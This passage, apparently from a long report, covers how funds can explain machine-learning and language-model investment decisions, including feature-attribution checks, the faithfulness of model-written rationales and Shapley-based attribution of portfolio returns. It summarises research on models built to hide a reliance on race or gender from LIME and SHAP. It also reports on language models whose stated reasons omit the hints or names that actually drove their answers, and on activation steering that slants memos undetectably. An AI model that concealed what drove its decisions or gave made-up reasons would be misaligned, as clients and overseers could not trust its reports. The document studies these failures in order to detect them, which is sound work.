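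The researchers then applied six methods to models of four datasets and compared the results in pairs. One model was a neural network that predicted a criminal-risk score from only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic, using each word as a feature. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same rank under both methods. A fund model with 200 features may have the same problem. On images divided into a few large patches, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so reporting on a few feature families may well be safer than reporting on single features.

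In a further study, 25 participants looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses about daily work described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements, is rough because it comes from just 14 people. The reliance on intuition is still worrying in a fund, because a portfolio manager who believes in momentum will tend to pick the method that gives momentum as the explanation.

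Taking a vote among methods does not solve this, since several methods can share the same faulty assumption. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much they agree. If a developer can adjust agreement, agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model.

### Models that tie on accuracy

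The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same dataset with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the effect as common across many kinds of datasets. Such ties are especially likely among a fund's models because share returns are mostly noise. A manager who retrains the model every year may therefore see the fund's stated reasons for its positions change while its results stay much the same.

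*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings for every pair of 20 training runs and found that agreement depended on the type of model. Two runs of a boosted-tree model typically shared four or five of their top five features, while two runs of a neural network shared fewer than three. Top-five lists from different types of model shared about three features on average. The data concern shipments, so the exact numbers won't carry over to shares, but the design is easy to copy.

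Evidence from shares supports this. Liang and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network on the same 18 features for 346 large American companies and tested them on data from 2006 to 2024. Summed over a year, a feature pushed the proposed weights in the same direction under both models only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models agreed more often on the features that mattered most to the Sharpe ratio, where the signs matched on roughly 70% of days.

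Both explanations can be faithful in such a case, because the two models may rely on different factors. But the manager can't say that "the data" point to momentum if an equally accurate model trained on the same data relies on something else.

Some of the instability comes from SHAP rather than the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates variation due to the trained model from variation due to randomness in SHAP, such as which cases it uses for comparison. A firm can do the same by rerunning SHAP on one fixed model with several seeds and comparison samples, then retraining the model with the SHAP settings fixed. If the top feature changes when only SHAP is rerun, the firm needs more sampling before it can learn anything from the retraining.

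High stability can be misleading too. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how well feature rankings agreed across 30 random subsets of the test data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, boosted trees scored 0.99 and one type of neural network scored 0.50. Another network scored 1.00, but its explanation covered only a compressed version of its inputs, not the original features. A program that named momentum as the reason for every share would also score 1, regardless of how the model worked.

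### Explanations that hide the real reason

The errors described so far are unintentional, but a developer can also build a model whose explanations conceal how it makes decisions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Using data on criminal risk, violent crime and loans, they built models whose decisions about real people depended only on race or gender. They report that standard LIME and SHAP software did not identify the sensitive feature as important in any test case.

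This is possible because both methods test a model largely on artificial cases, and the model may behave differently on real ones. In a fund, the hidden feature might be one that the client's mandate forbids. Running SHAP more times will not reveal it, because every run can produce the same harmless-looking explanation.

A better test uses the fund's past orders. A reviewer can find pairs of shares that are nearly identical on the features the manager names, and check whether the orders still differ systematically with the suspected feature. The reviewer should work from the trading system's own records, not from a copy of the model supplied by its developers. It is also sensible for someone outside the development team to produce the explanations, even where nobody suspects bad faith.

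### A checking procedure

Four tests cover most of the honest failures, and a firm can run them on a sample of positions before it shows any explanation to a client:

1. Plant a signal with a known effect and see whether the explanation recovers it.
2. Remove the features that the explanation names and measure how far the forecast moves.
3. Repeat the explanation across random seeds, retrained models and at least one other type of model.
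4. Compare the fast method used every day with a slow, accurate calculation.

An analyst can test an explanation method by planting a signal whose correct credit is known in advance. The cleanest way is to add a term to the finished model, such as 0.1 times a random score that averages zero. A share that scores 2 should then get a credit of 0.2 for that score, and any other figure is an error in the explanation. The analyst can also plant the signal in the historical returns and retrain the model. This is more realistic, but a failure may then mean that the model never learned the signal. It also helps to add a purely random feature, because the size of its credits shows how much is noise. A real feature whose credits are no larger than that doesn't belong in a client report.

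Explanations often pass such tests. *TempShap* (2026) planted signals at known delays in artificial time series, and three ways of computing the credits all placed them within one time step of the correct delay. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) added a price feature with a known effect and found a correlation of 0.96 between the feature's SHAP values and that effect. *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees* (2025) simulated a share market with redundant and useless company characteristics, and its tree method still identified the ones that mattered.

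The task is harder with many features. In a simulation with 1,000 features, *RoSHAP* (2026) found that a single SHAP run could miss true signals. Averaging ten runs on resampled data put eight of the true signals in the top 12 but ranked another 317th. Planted signals also tend to be simple, and the 2025 forecasting study describes reliably crediting interactions between features as an unsolved problem.

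The removal test checks whether the features an explanation names matter to the forecast. An analyst replaces them with average values, reruns the model, and compares the change in the forecast with the change from replacing the same number of features at random. *NVExplain* (2026) ran a version of this test on four forecasting datasets, replacing the past periods that each method ranked highest. On exchange-rate data, the pass rate was 17% for random choices and 84% for integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's slopes from a neutral input to the real one. Attention weights, the numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each past period counts, did worse than random choices, with a pass rate of 13%. Results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another, since a SHAP variant for time series scored between 44% and 99% across the four datasets.

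Removing a feature to test its effect is more complicated when the model has another feature that is nearly the same. If a model puts a weight of 0.1 on each of the two momentum scores, removing one halves the effect of momentum on the forecast. If the analyst then retrains the model, it puts more weight on the other score and the forecasts hardly change. Retraining therefore tests whether the fund could do without the feature. To explain a current position, the analyst needs to remove the feature without retraining, because that shows what the existing model uses.

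The comparison with a slow calculation matters because the everyday figures usually come from a shortcut. Liang and colleagues' shortcut estimates each feature's contribution to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from the effect of a very small change in that feature. They compared its estimates with Shapley values from more than 500 sampled sets of features and found a correlation of about 0.90 for the neural network and 0.76 for the boosted trees. For the boosted trees, the shortcut therefore accounts for only about 58% of the variation in the slower figures. Correlation also can't detect errors of scale, since a shortcut that halved every contribution would still have a correlation of 1. The firm should therefore also record the average size of the gap between the two sets of figures and how often their signs differ.

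### Explaining the model and explaining the market

An explanation that passes every test still describes only the model. Suppose a model relies heavily on analysts' upgrades. Strong orders that the analysts have heard about may lead to both the upgrades and the price rises, without the upgrades causing the rises. Or the model may have picked up a coincidence in its training data. An explanation that credits the upgrades would be faithful in either case, because the model did rely on them.

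Clients can easily take "We hold the share because it is cheap" as a claim that cheap shares go up. To support that claim, the manager needs evidence about returns, starting with how the feature has performed since the training data ended. Even a good record shows only that the feature predicts returns, not that it causes them. This distinction matters when conditions change or other investors start trading on the same signal.

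*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) points out that the forces behind returns vary with business cycles, policy and crises. A SHAP explanation from a single date therefore can't fully convey how the model responds to current conditions. The paper recommends also describing how the model behaved in similar past conditions and what the market did next.

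Liang and colleagues show that the features a model relies on can differ greatly from those that earn money. In their neural network, 13 of the 18 features improved the Sharpe ratio before trading costs, but only 6 did after costs. Two short-horizon features that helped before costs were the most harmful after them.

They also tested whether each feature's contribution in each year was distinguishable from luck. Depending on the model and on whether they counted costs, between 7% and 10% of the contributions were statistically significant at the 5% level, where luck alone would produce about 5%. For the rest, a year of daily returns was not enough to tell whether the feature had helped or hurt. The test treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from retraining.

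### What to tell a client about the error

A client who receives a credit of 0.77 for momentum, to two decimal places, will assume that the second decimal means something. The manager should round the figure and give a range. Suppose the share with a forecast of 1.4% has been through the checks. An honest note might read:

> Our model forecasts a 1.4% return for this share next month, 1.2 percentage points above its average forecast. Momentum accounts for about 0.8 of those points. We trained the model 20 times, and momentum's contribution ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 points and was the largest in 19 runs. Value and low volatility swapped ranks in eight runs, so we do not rank them. These figures describe how our model reached its forecast and do not measure how likely the forecast is to be right.

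The numbers are invented, but a firm can produce real ones from the repeated runs in its checking procedure. The range should come from retraining the model, because SHAP's sampling error is usually smaller and is easy to reduce by running SHAP longer. A manager who quotes only the sampling error will make the explanation look more certain than it is.

The note should also name the method, since another reasonable method could change the order of the features. If a feature's sign flips between runs, the manager should tell the client that the direction of its effect is unclear. If removing the named features moves the forecast no more than removing random ones, the manager has no explanation to give for that position and should say so.

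## When a language model chooses the trade or writes the reasons

A language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, could produce the client note above in seconds. Funds can also use one much earlier in the investment process, and what they need to explain depends on where they use it.

A language model can turn text into a feature for a forecasting model. For example, it might read an electricity company's earnings call and score the tone at +0.7, which the forecasting model then uses alongside momentum and value. SHAP may credit 0.3 points of the forecast to "tone of the call", but the client still doesn't know why the call scored +0.7. A language model can also run as an *agent* that looks up data, operates other software and proposes or places trades, in which case there may be no separate forecast to examine. It can also write the commentary on a position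 that another model chose, working from a table that shows how much credit each feature received.

### What funds say they do

Large investment firms mostly describe using language models for research. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, reports that the hedge fund firm Bridgewater keeps more than 100 million documents in a store that supports AI-generated economic forecasts and investment signals. Bridgewater's AI agents suggest research questions, and investors decide which to pursue. At a unit of the investment firm Apollo, AI software assembles proposed portfolios of 200 to 400 loans. A manager there said the software gets the portfolios 80% to 90% complete and people finish them.

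Hedgeweek's October 2026 article *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* adds that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. Citadel encourages its fundamental investors to use AI to challenge their ideas, not to form the investment case. Neither article mentions a fund whose agents trade without approval, or one that uses a language model for client commentary. These are the firms' own accounts, and Robinson thinks the firms have become more open largely because they need to recruit.

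Language model agents trade real money for the general public. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency. Agents running on a Qwen3 model traded these accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026, in a market of 12 memecoins, which are tokens that usually start as jokes.

### Why fluent reasons are a risk

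When a language model is asked for a decision and then a reason, it has already written "buy" by the time it writes the reason. The reason has to fit that decision but doesn't have to describe the computation that produced it. Asking for the reasons first helps less than it seems to, because the decision can still depend on something they leave out. People also give unreliable reasons, but a language model can write a polished paragraph on each of 500 positions overnight, which people rarely do.

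Polished writing can also hide ordinary mistakes. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found coherent, persuasive stock recommendations that rested on inconsistent data, misread figures and faulty arithmetic. Profits don't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five models beat an expert's profit benchmark, but the quality of their reasoning varied widely.

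A language model that comments on another model's position also has only the record of what the fund did. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) assessed explanations that language models wrote from investors' trading records. One explained sales of Walmart and Microsoft shares as profit-taking after a price rise, though the records didn't show the motive. Another interpreted steady holdings and repeated price checks as a deliberate strategy of waiting. A client would probably find both explanations reasonable.

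### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers can measure omissions from a model's stated reasons by adding a misleading hint to a question and keeping the cases in which the hint influenced the answer. In those cases, they know the hint was part of the real reason. Many recent models write a "thinking" text before the final answer and may mention the hint in either.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases. The hint appeared in both the thinking text and the answer in 32.4% of them, only in the thinking text in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Anyone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. These figures may understate the problem, because the study identified mentions by keyword search, and a text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model relied on it.

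The gap between thinking text and answers is extreme for some models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts mentioned hints, but none of its answers did. For Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8% and 3.0%. A fund that uses such a model should store the thinking text as well as the answer, although even the thinking text will sometimes omit something that influenced the answer.

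A fund's reviewer doesn't know in advance which influences to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for them. One language model proposes factors that might matter, and the search flags any that significantly change another model's decisions without appearing in that model's stated justifications. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loan approval and university admissions), it found factors such as writing formality and Spanish fluency. A fund could use the same method to test whether a chief executive's formal manner raises the tone score of an earnings call.

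### The same test on investment decisions

In the clearest investment test, *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed company names and had agents trade large Chinese shares using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. Any mention of a brand or a valuation in the agents' reasons had to come from elsewhere, most likely the model's training text.

Given company names, Step-3.5-Flash bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai, citing partly its status as a "liquor leader". For a chipmaker it bought, it cited partly a price jump on 18 October, a date that the researchers say it could not have recovered from its inputs. In one check, the model traded when given the names but did not trade in any of the 25 trials that gave it the same numbers under code names. In other runs, where it could use tools to look up more price data, it did trade under code names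 and cited only returns, volatility and other price-based measures.

With the names hidden but the dates visible, the model bought one anonymous share, saying its "fundamental support" remained strong, and sold some of another, saying its valuation was high. The influence of a famous name is at least a real cause, but these reasons had no basis, because the model had no accounts or valuations for either share.

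Names also matter when a model has company accounts. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) asked a language model to pick the 20 best value investments from about 500 large American companies, using figures on valuation, growth, quality and dividends. Revealing the ticker symbols changed an average of 7 of the 20 picks. A reason such as "low price relative to earnings" could be true of every share on both lists and still not explain why the picks changed.

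Other influences are just as easy to miss. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' ratings moved towards a human analyst's rating when the researchers left it in the report they gave the models. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, told nine models about one company with 16 good and 8 bad reports and another with 8 good and 4 bad. The ratio is the same, but most of the models significantly favoured the company with more reports. An investor might defend that choice by arguing that more evidence reduces uncertainty. But a client who reads only a list of good news would not learn that the number of reports affected the choice.

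### Changing the inputs and running the model again

Suppose an agent buys a retailer's stock "because margins are improving". An analyst can change the data so that margins are falling, leave everything else the same and rerun the agent. If it still buys, and now cites strong sales growth, improving margins were not necessary for the decision. This resembles the removal test for feature credits, except that the analyst checks the written reasons as well as the decision.

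The analyst needs to run the agent several times on the original data before altering any of it. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that small differences in wording can flip a model from buying to selling. If 20% of decisions change when the analyst has altered nothing, a single flip after an alteration is weak evidence that the alteration caused it.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) ran this kind of test on models that match patients to clinical trials. The researchers edited the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. GPT-5 reversed its decision only 59.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 65.0%. A second language model screened the edited records for contradictions and may have made mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

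Developers can build such checks into the system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, reports an increase from 0.57 to 0.76 in a score that measures faithfulness when evidence is removed.

The test is less reliable on text than on a table of numbers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may still rely on a fact deleted from the input if it learned that fact in training. Edited text can also read unnaturally and trigger behaviour, such as a refusal, that is unrelated to the missing fact.

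With enough decisions, an analyst can fit a global surrogate to the language model's choices instead of relying on its stated reasons. *One Size Fits None* (2026) did this for investment advice and found that a few client traits, above all self-reported risk tolerance, dominated the recommended allocations. An adviser's letter that discusses a client's age, income and goals at equal length would therefore misrepresent what drove the recommendation.

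*AlphaForgeBench* proposes avoiding much of the difficulty by having the language model write a formula or trading strategy instead of choosing each trade. A person can read the formula, and ordinary software applies it the same way every day. The model's reasons for suggesting the formula may still be unreliable, but they are no longer needed to explain a position.

### Tying every claim to stored data

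When a language model writes commentary on another model's forecasts, a fund can require a source for each factual claim. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* gives every stored fact an identifier. A stored fact might be the six-month change in how heavily a boosted-tree model relies on momentum. The language model must attach an identifier to each factual claim, and a program checks whether the claim matches the stored fact.

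When the largest model tested had to work out trends from raw monthly figures, only 69.6% of its claims matched the data. That rose to 90.3% when ordinary code calculated the trends in advance, and to 99.6% when the code also calculated which features had overtaken others. A fund should therefore do the arithmetic in other software and use the language model only to write the sentences.

The check applies to a structured list of claims that the model writes alongside the commentary, so it could miss an error in the prose. The commentary also reads rather like a list, and another language model scored it about 2 out of 5 for drawing the evidence together.

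Omissions need a separate check, because a commentary can cite every claim correctly and still leave out the largest driver. The paper describes an earlier audit of AI-written credit reports that found missing dominant features, reversed signs and features that were not in the evidence. A program can catch missing dominant features by checking that the commentary mentions every feature family that accounts for more than a set share of the total credit, such as a tenth.

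### Looking inside the model

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a model from its internal calculations instead of its inputs and outputs. Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, applied it to financial text in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) and published a version of the paper on Risk.net in September 2026.

They began with GPT-2, a small, old language model. They gave it the words "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely" and converted the numbers inside each layer into a prediction of the next word. Early layers favoured "fall" over "rise", and later ones favoured "rise". The model normally does this conversion only at its final step, so the early readings may not mean much.

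To find which parts of GPT-2 affected the answer, they compared sound prompts with altered versions that pointed to the wrong answer. They copied the internal numbers of one *attention head* at a time from the sound run into the altered run and measured how far this restored the correct word. Attention heads carry information between words, and GPT-2 has 144 of them. A few heads in layers 8 and 10 did most to restore the correct word, while some in layer 9 worked against it.

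A single internal number usually takes part in representing several unrelated ideas. To separate them, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of internal numbers *x* as a combination of a few recognisable patterns:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b), x′ = W₂h

Here h gives the strength of each pattern, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x′ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many patterns at once. For Google's Gemma-2B model, the autoencoder had 16,384 patterns. The researchers labelled each one by increasing its strength while the model completed a definition of the word "X". When they increased the strength of pattern 471, the model wrote a definition about credit and financial risk.

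They then increased pattern 471 while Gemma sorted financial statements into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Correct "very positive" labels rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements mislabelled "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36. The pattern therefore affects the labels. Repeating the test with unrelated patterns would show whether the effect is specific to credit risk.

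The experiment closest to trading used the strengths of such patterns in news headlines to train a decision tree that predicts whether a share price will rise or fall. Anyone can read the tree, but one of its important features is the presence of place names, whose link to price moves could easily be a coincidence in the data.

These experiments explain a word, a label or a predicted price direction, which is much simpler than explaining a portfolio. A fund's position may depend on thousands of documents, a forecast for every share and an optimiser. Tatsat and Shater concede that tracing circuits by hand is infeasible in much larger models. They also note that finding an important attention head doesn't always show how a factor such as volatility affected the final decision.

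In a test closer to an actual trade, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026, *Your AI, On a Dial*) gave models equal amounts of good and bad evidence about 427 companies and made them choose between buying and selling. Qwen3-8B chose to buy about 79% of the time. Adding a constant to one of the model's internal numbers brought the split close to even and changed 29.6% of its decisions. Two of the five models tested had no clear preference for either choice to begin with.

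The written reasons changed with the decisions. Given identical evidence on JPMorgan and NVIDIA, Qwen3-8B switched from buy to sell and its reasons shifted towards downside risks. When the model searched earnings calls for its own evidence, a similar adjustment increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in its search queries and by 74% in its final memo. Both the original and the adjusted memo could cite real passages for every claim, so a citation check would not reveal the slant.

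A fund that rents a model from a commercial supplier usually can't adjust it this way, because it lacks access to the model's internal numbers. It can still run the balanced-evidence test, which needs only the model's answers, and tell clients how often the model chooses to buy when the evidence is balanced.

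## Attributing what the portfolio earned

Most clients ask about the fund's return rather than a single position, and a manager can give them one kind of answer without looking inside the model.

### The report clients already receive

The standard client report uses a method that Gary Brinson, Randolph Hood and Gilbert Beebower published in 1986. The method compares the fund with its benchmark sector by sector. Suppose the benchmark is half technology and half utilities. In one quarter, its technology shares return 10% and its utilities 2%, so the benchmark returns 6%. The fund holds 70% in technology, where its shares return 9%, and 30% in utilities, where they return 4%. The fund returns 7.5% overall, so its active return is 1.5 percentage points.

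The fund's weight and return in a sector are w and r, and the benchmark's are W and R. The method divides the 1.5 points into three effects.

| Effect | Formula | Technology | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | (w − W) × R | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Selection | W × (r − R) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | (w − W) × (r − R) | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The fund gained 1.6 points by holding more of the better sector and 0.5 from its choice of shares within sectors. The combination of the two lost 0.6, because the fund held more in technology, where its shares lagged, and less in utilities, where they did well.

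Some managers add the interaction to selection, which changes selection from +0.5 to −0.1. The usual argument for this, according to *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021), is that firms often choose their sectors first and then the shares within them. Some investment committees do work this way, but a model that forecasts 2,000 shares one by one and passes the forecasts to an optimiser makes neither decision. The fund may hold 70% technology only because technology shares had high momentum, and sector may not even be one of the model's features.

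Grouping the same holdings differently changes the attribution and can make a fund's apparent skill at picking shares disappear. Suppose half the benchmark is in high-momentum shares, which return 9%, and half in low-momentum shares, which return 3%. The fund has 80% in the first group, returning 8.5%, and 20% in the second, returning 3.5%. The benchmark still returns 6% and the fund 7.5%, but allocation is now 1.8 percentage points, selection is zero and interaction is −0.3.

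The arithmetic in both tables is correct, and anyone with the holdings and prices can check it. But it is misleading for the manager to write "we gained 1.6 points from our decision to favour technology" when nobody made that decision.

### Removing one signal at a time

A model-driven fund can instead attribute its return to signals, the features or groups of features behind its forecasts. The obvious way is to switch a signal off, run a *backtest* (a simulation of the strategy on past data) and measure how much the return falls.

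Suppose the fund uses two overlapping signals. Either alone earns 4%, and both together earn 5%. Removing either one lowers the return by 1 point, so crediting each signal with the return lost by removing it leaves 3 of the 5 points unexplained. Crediting each with what it earns alone gives 4 points each, or 8 in total. The Shapley value averages what a signal adds over all the orders in which the signals can be added. Each signal adds 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each is credited with 2.5, and the credits add up to 5.

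Removal can also give too much credit. If two signals earn nothing separately but 5% together, removing either one lowers the return by 5 points, so their credits add up to 10 points. Each signal's Shapley value is again 2.5 points.

If the fund pays a supplier for one of the overlapping signals, cancelling the contract will reduce its return by 1 point, not by the 2.5 credited to the signal. Moehle and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of a data source with the return credited to it, but the 1-point removal figure is the right one for deciding whether to cancel.

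### Switching parts of the process on and off

Moehle and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the whole investment process. Any part that a manager could have left out can receive credit, such as a forecast, a borrowing limit or a rule that excludes certain companies. They backtest the process with every combination of parts switched on and off, and average what each part adds. The method can attribute the portfolio's return, risk, tax bill or amount of trading.

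They set out four requirements for a good attribution. The credits and the baseline must add up to the actual result, the baseline must equal the result with everything off, identical parts must get identical credit, and a part's credit must not fall if its contribution to every combination stays the same or rises. Only the Shapley value meets all four. Brinson's original method is the "add each one alone" approach with two parts, allocation and selection, and its interaction line is the amount that approach leaves unassigned. For the fund above, the Shapley value splits the −0.6 interaction equally between the two parts, which gives 1.3 to allocation and 0.2 to selection.

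The choice of method makes a modest difference when there are two parts. Their larger example has seven: five return forecasts, a term that discourages trades with a high tax bill, and a 2% limit on risk relative to the benchmark. The portfolio holds American shares, the benchmark is the S&P 500, and the data run from 2002 to 2019. With all seven parts off, the portfolio tracks the index. The last two columns below show the sum of the baseline and the seven credits under the two simpler methods.

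| Measure, % per year | All parts off | All parts on | Total when adding each alone | Total when removing each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return after tax | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| Risk relative to the benchmark | 0.1 | 2.0 | 14.7 | −1.0 |
| Turnover | 0.0 | 100.2 | 805.8 | −43.6 |

A correct attribution would match the "all parts on" column. Adding each part on its own gives a total risk of 14.7% because any single forecast, without the limit or the other forecasts, pushes the portfolio far from the index. This method attributes no risk reduction to the limit, since a portfolio that tracks the index is already below it. Removing one part at a time also fails, because with the limit in place, dropping any one forecast leaves the risk at about 2%, so the method attributes none of the risk to any forecast.

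The effect of one part of the model can even change sign when the other parts are added. On its own, the tax term increases trading because it leads the portfolio to sell shares at a loss, but alongside the other parts it reduces trading because it discourages sales of shares that have gained.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes about 1,000 backtests for ten parts and about a billion for thirty, so Moehle and colleagues recommend using a random sample of combinations when there are more than ten or so parts. A more basic weakness is that all but one of the portfolios are hypothetical. If the backtest underestimates trading costs or uses data that nobody had at the time, the credits will be wrong even though they still add up to the total.

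### What the flexible part of the model earned

A client who pays extra for machine learning may want to know how much of the return a linear model could have earned. *Performance attribution of machine learning methods for stock returns prediction* (Daul, Jaisson and Nagy, 2022) answers this by dividing the performance of portfolios based on machine-learning forecasts into three effects.

The *linear* effect comes from giving each feature a fixed weight. The *marginal non-linear* effect comes from individual features whose effects are curved, such as distance to default in Robeco's model. The *interaction* effect comes from features that change one another's influence.

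Daul and colleagues used features based on prices, company accounts and investor sentiment. They attribute the advantage of tree models and neural networks to interactions between features and to strong regularisation, which restrains a model during training so that it doesn't fit noise. The interaction part had significant long-term performance that was stable over time and independent of the linear part. Nonlinear effects of single features had no predictive power.

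This makes the fund hard to explain, because the interactions that earned something are the hardest part of a forecast to put into words. The curves are easy to draw for a client but earned nothing. *Beyond the Black Box: An Intuitive Approach to Investment Prediction with Machine Learning* (Li, Turkington and Yazdani, 2020) had earlier applied the same three-way split to forecasts of currency returns. A fund could report its own split once a year, so that clients could see from the linear share how much of the strategy a simple formula could copy.

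### Which features earned the return over 49 years

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues go further and attribute a portfolio's results to the features themselves. Their data cover 207 characteristics of American companies, sorted into 20 groups of between six and 14. A boosted-tree model predicts which fifth of the market each share will fall into next month. The portfolio buys the shares predicted to fall in the top fifth and sells short those predicted to fall in the bottom fifth, putting more money in larger companies and excluding the smallest. They retrain the model every month and test it on the period from January 1973 to December 2021.

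Their sampling method for a single forecast, described earlier, extends to the whole portfolio:

1. Draw a random order of the 20 groups. Before any group is known, assume that the investor holds the market portfolio.
2. Give the model the real values of the first group only, and average its forecasts over values from the training data for the other 19. Build the long-short portfolio from those forecasts in every month.
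3. Calculate the Sharpe ratio over the whole period. The change from the market's Sharpe ratio is the first group's credit. Then add the second group, and so on.
4. Repeat for 100 orders and average each group's credits.

The same procedure works for the average return, the volatility or the largest drawdown, and it never retrains a model without a feature.

The portfolio returned 22.6% a year with a volatility of 12.5%, giving a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Its largest drawdown was 15.7%, compared with 54.4% for the market. Four groups of features account for 0.86 (65%) of the 1.33 improvement in the Sharpe ratio over the market. The table shows the credit for each of these groups and for some of the other groups.

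| Feature group | Average return, points per year | Sharpe ratio, 1973–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 1973–2002 | Sharpe ratio, 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market (baseline) | 7.44 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Risk | 4.82 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Earnings | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Seasonal momentum | 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Momentum | 4.50 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Investment | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
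| Ownership | −0.96 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Whole portfolio, all 20 groups | 22.58 | 1.80 | 2.38 | 0.95 |

Momentum added almost as much return as the risk group but less than half as much to the Sharpe ratio, because it also raised volatility by 2.3 points. A manager can therefore change which signal looks best by choosing which measure to report.

The names of feature groups can also mislead clients. The "risk" group contains features such as a share's volatility and its largest recent daily gain, and it slightly lowered the portfolio's volatility. Most of its contribution to alpha came from short positions, so the model probably made much of this money by betting against certain kinds of volatile share. A client told only that "risk contributed most" would assume almost the opposite, that investors were paid for taking risk.

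After 2002, the portfolio's average return fell from 29.7% a year to 11.3%, almost exactly the market's 11.2% in the same years, though with less volatility. The credit for risk features dropped from 0.60 to 0.04, and credit turned negative for both momentum and reversal, a group of features based on past price moves that tend to undo themselves. Earnings, seasonal momentum (how a share did in the same calendar month of earlier years) and investment kept contributing. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that investors may have learned of the patterns from published research and traded on them until they disappeared. A client shown a chart of the full 49 years in 2021 would have credited risk features first, though they had added almost nothing for two decades.

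They also switched off one group at a time. The credits for alpha, measured against six known factors, added up to 27.7 points, although the portfolio had earned 19.5. The risk group got 7.9 points instead of 4.3, and five groups changed sign. One would expect an excess like this if the groups earn more together than separately, which fits Daul and colleagues' finding about interactions.

These numbers leave out trading costs, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues mention as an extension. A portfolio that re-sorts its shares every month may trade heavily, so a client would have earned less than the figures imply.

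The attribution also depends on the choice of baseline. The first group in every order gets credit for the move from holding the market to holding a long-short portfolio, which would reduce exposure to market crashes even if the forecasts were poor. That design probably explains some of the smaller drawdown. The market is a sensible baseline for a client whose alternative is an index fund, but a hedge fund that promises to beat cash should use cash.

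A chart of feature credits also can't show the effect of the researchers' decisions. When they trained the same kind of model on the same 207 features to predict the size of the return instead of the right fifth of the market, the Sharpe ratio was 0.71 rather than 1.80. That gap came from their choice of target.

The calculation covered 588 months of trading and required about 176 trillion model runs, which took 580 months of processor time spread over many processors. At that rate, a quarter of trading would need about three months of processor time, or roughly a day on 100 processors. Averaging over a tenth as much training data gave similar results.

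### Following a feature through trading costs

A signal that is profitable before trading costs can lose money after them. Liang and colleagues trace each feature's effect from portfolio weights through trading and costs to the net Sharpe ratio. Their boosted trees and neural network trade daily, mostly on features that measure how far a share has moved from its usual relationship with the market and how quickly it tends to return.

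They attach a dial to each feature, set to 1, and calculate how fast each quantity would change if someone turned the dial up slightly. Standard SHAP software supplies an estimate for the first link, from the feature to the model's proposed weights. Calculus supplies the rest, because each later quantity is a known formula of the one before. For the daily return after costs the rule is

φ(net return) = φ(gross return) − c × φ(turnover)

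Here φ is a feature's effect on the quantity in brackets, and c is the cost of trading, which they set at 0.05% of the amount traded. Suppose a feature adds 1 point a year to the gross return but also adds 10% of the portfolio to each day's trading. Over 252 trading days that extra trading costs 1.26 points, so the feature loses 0.26 points a year. The last link is

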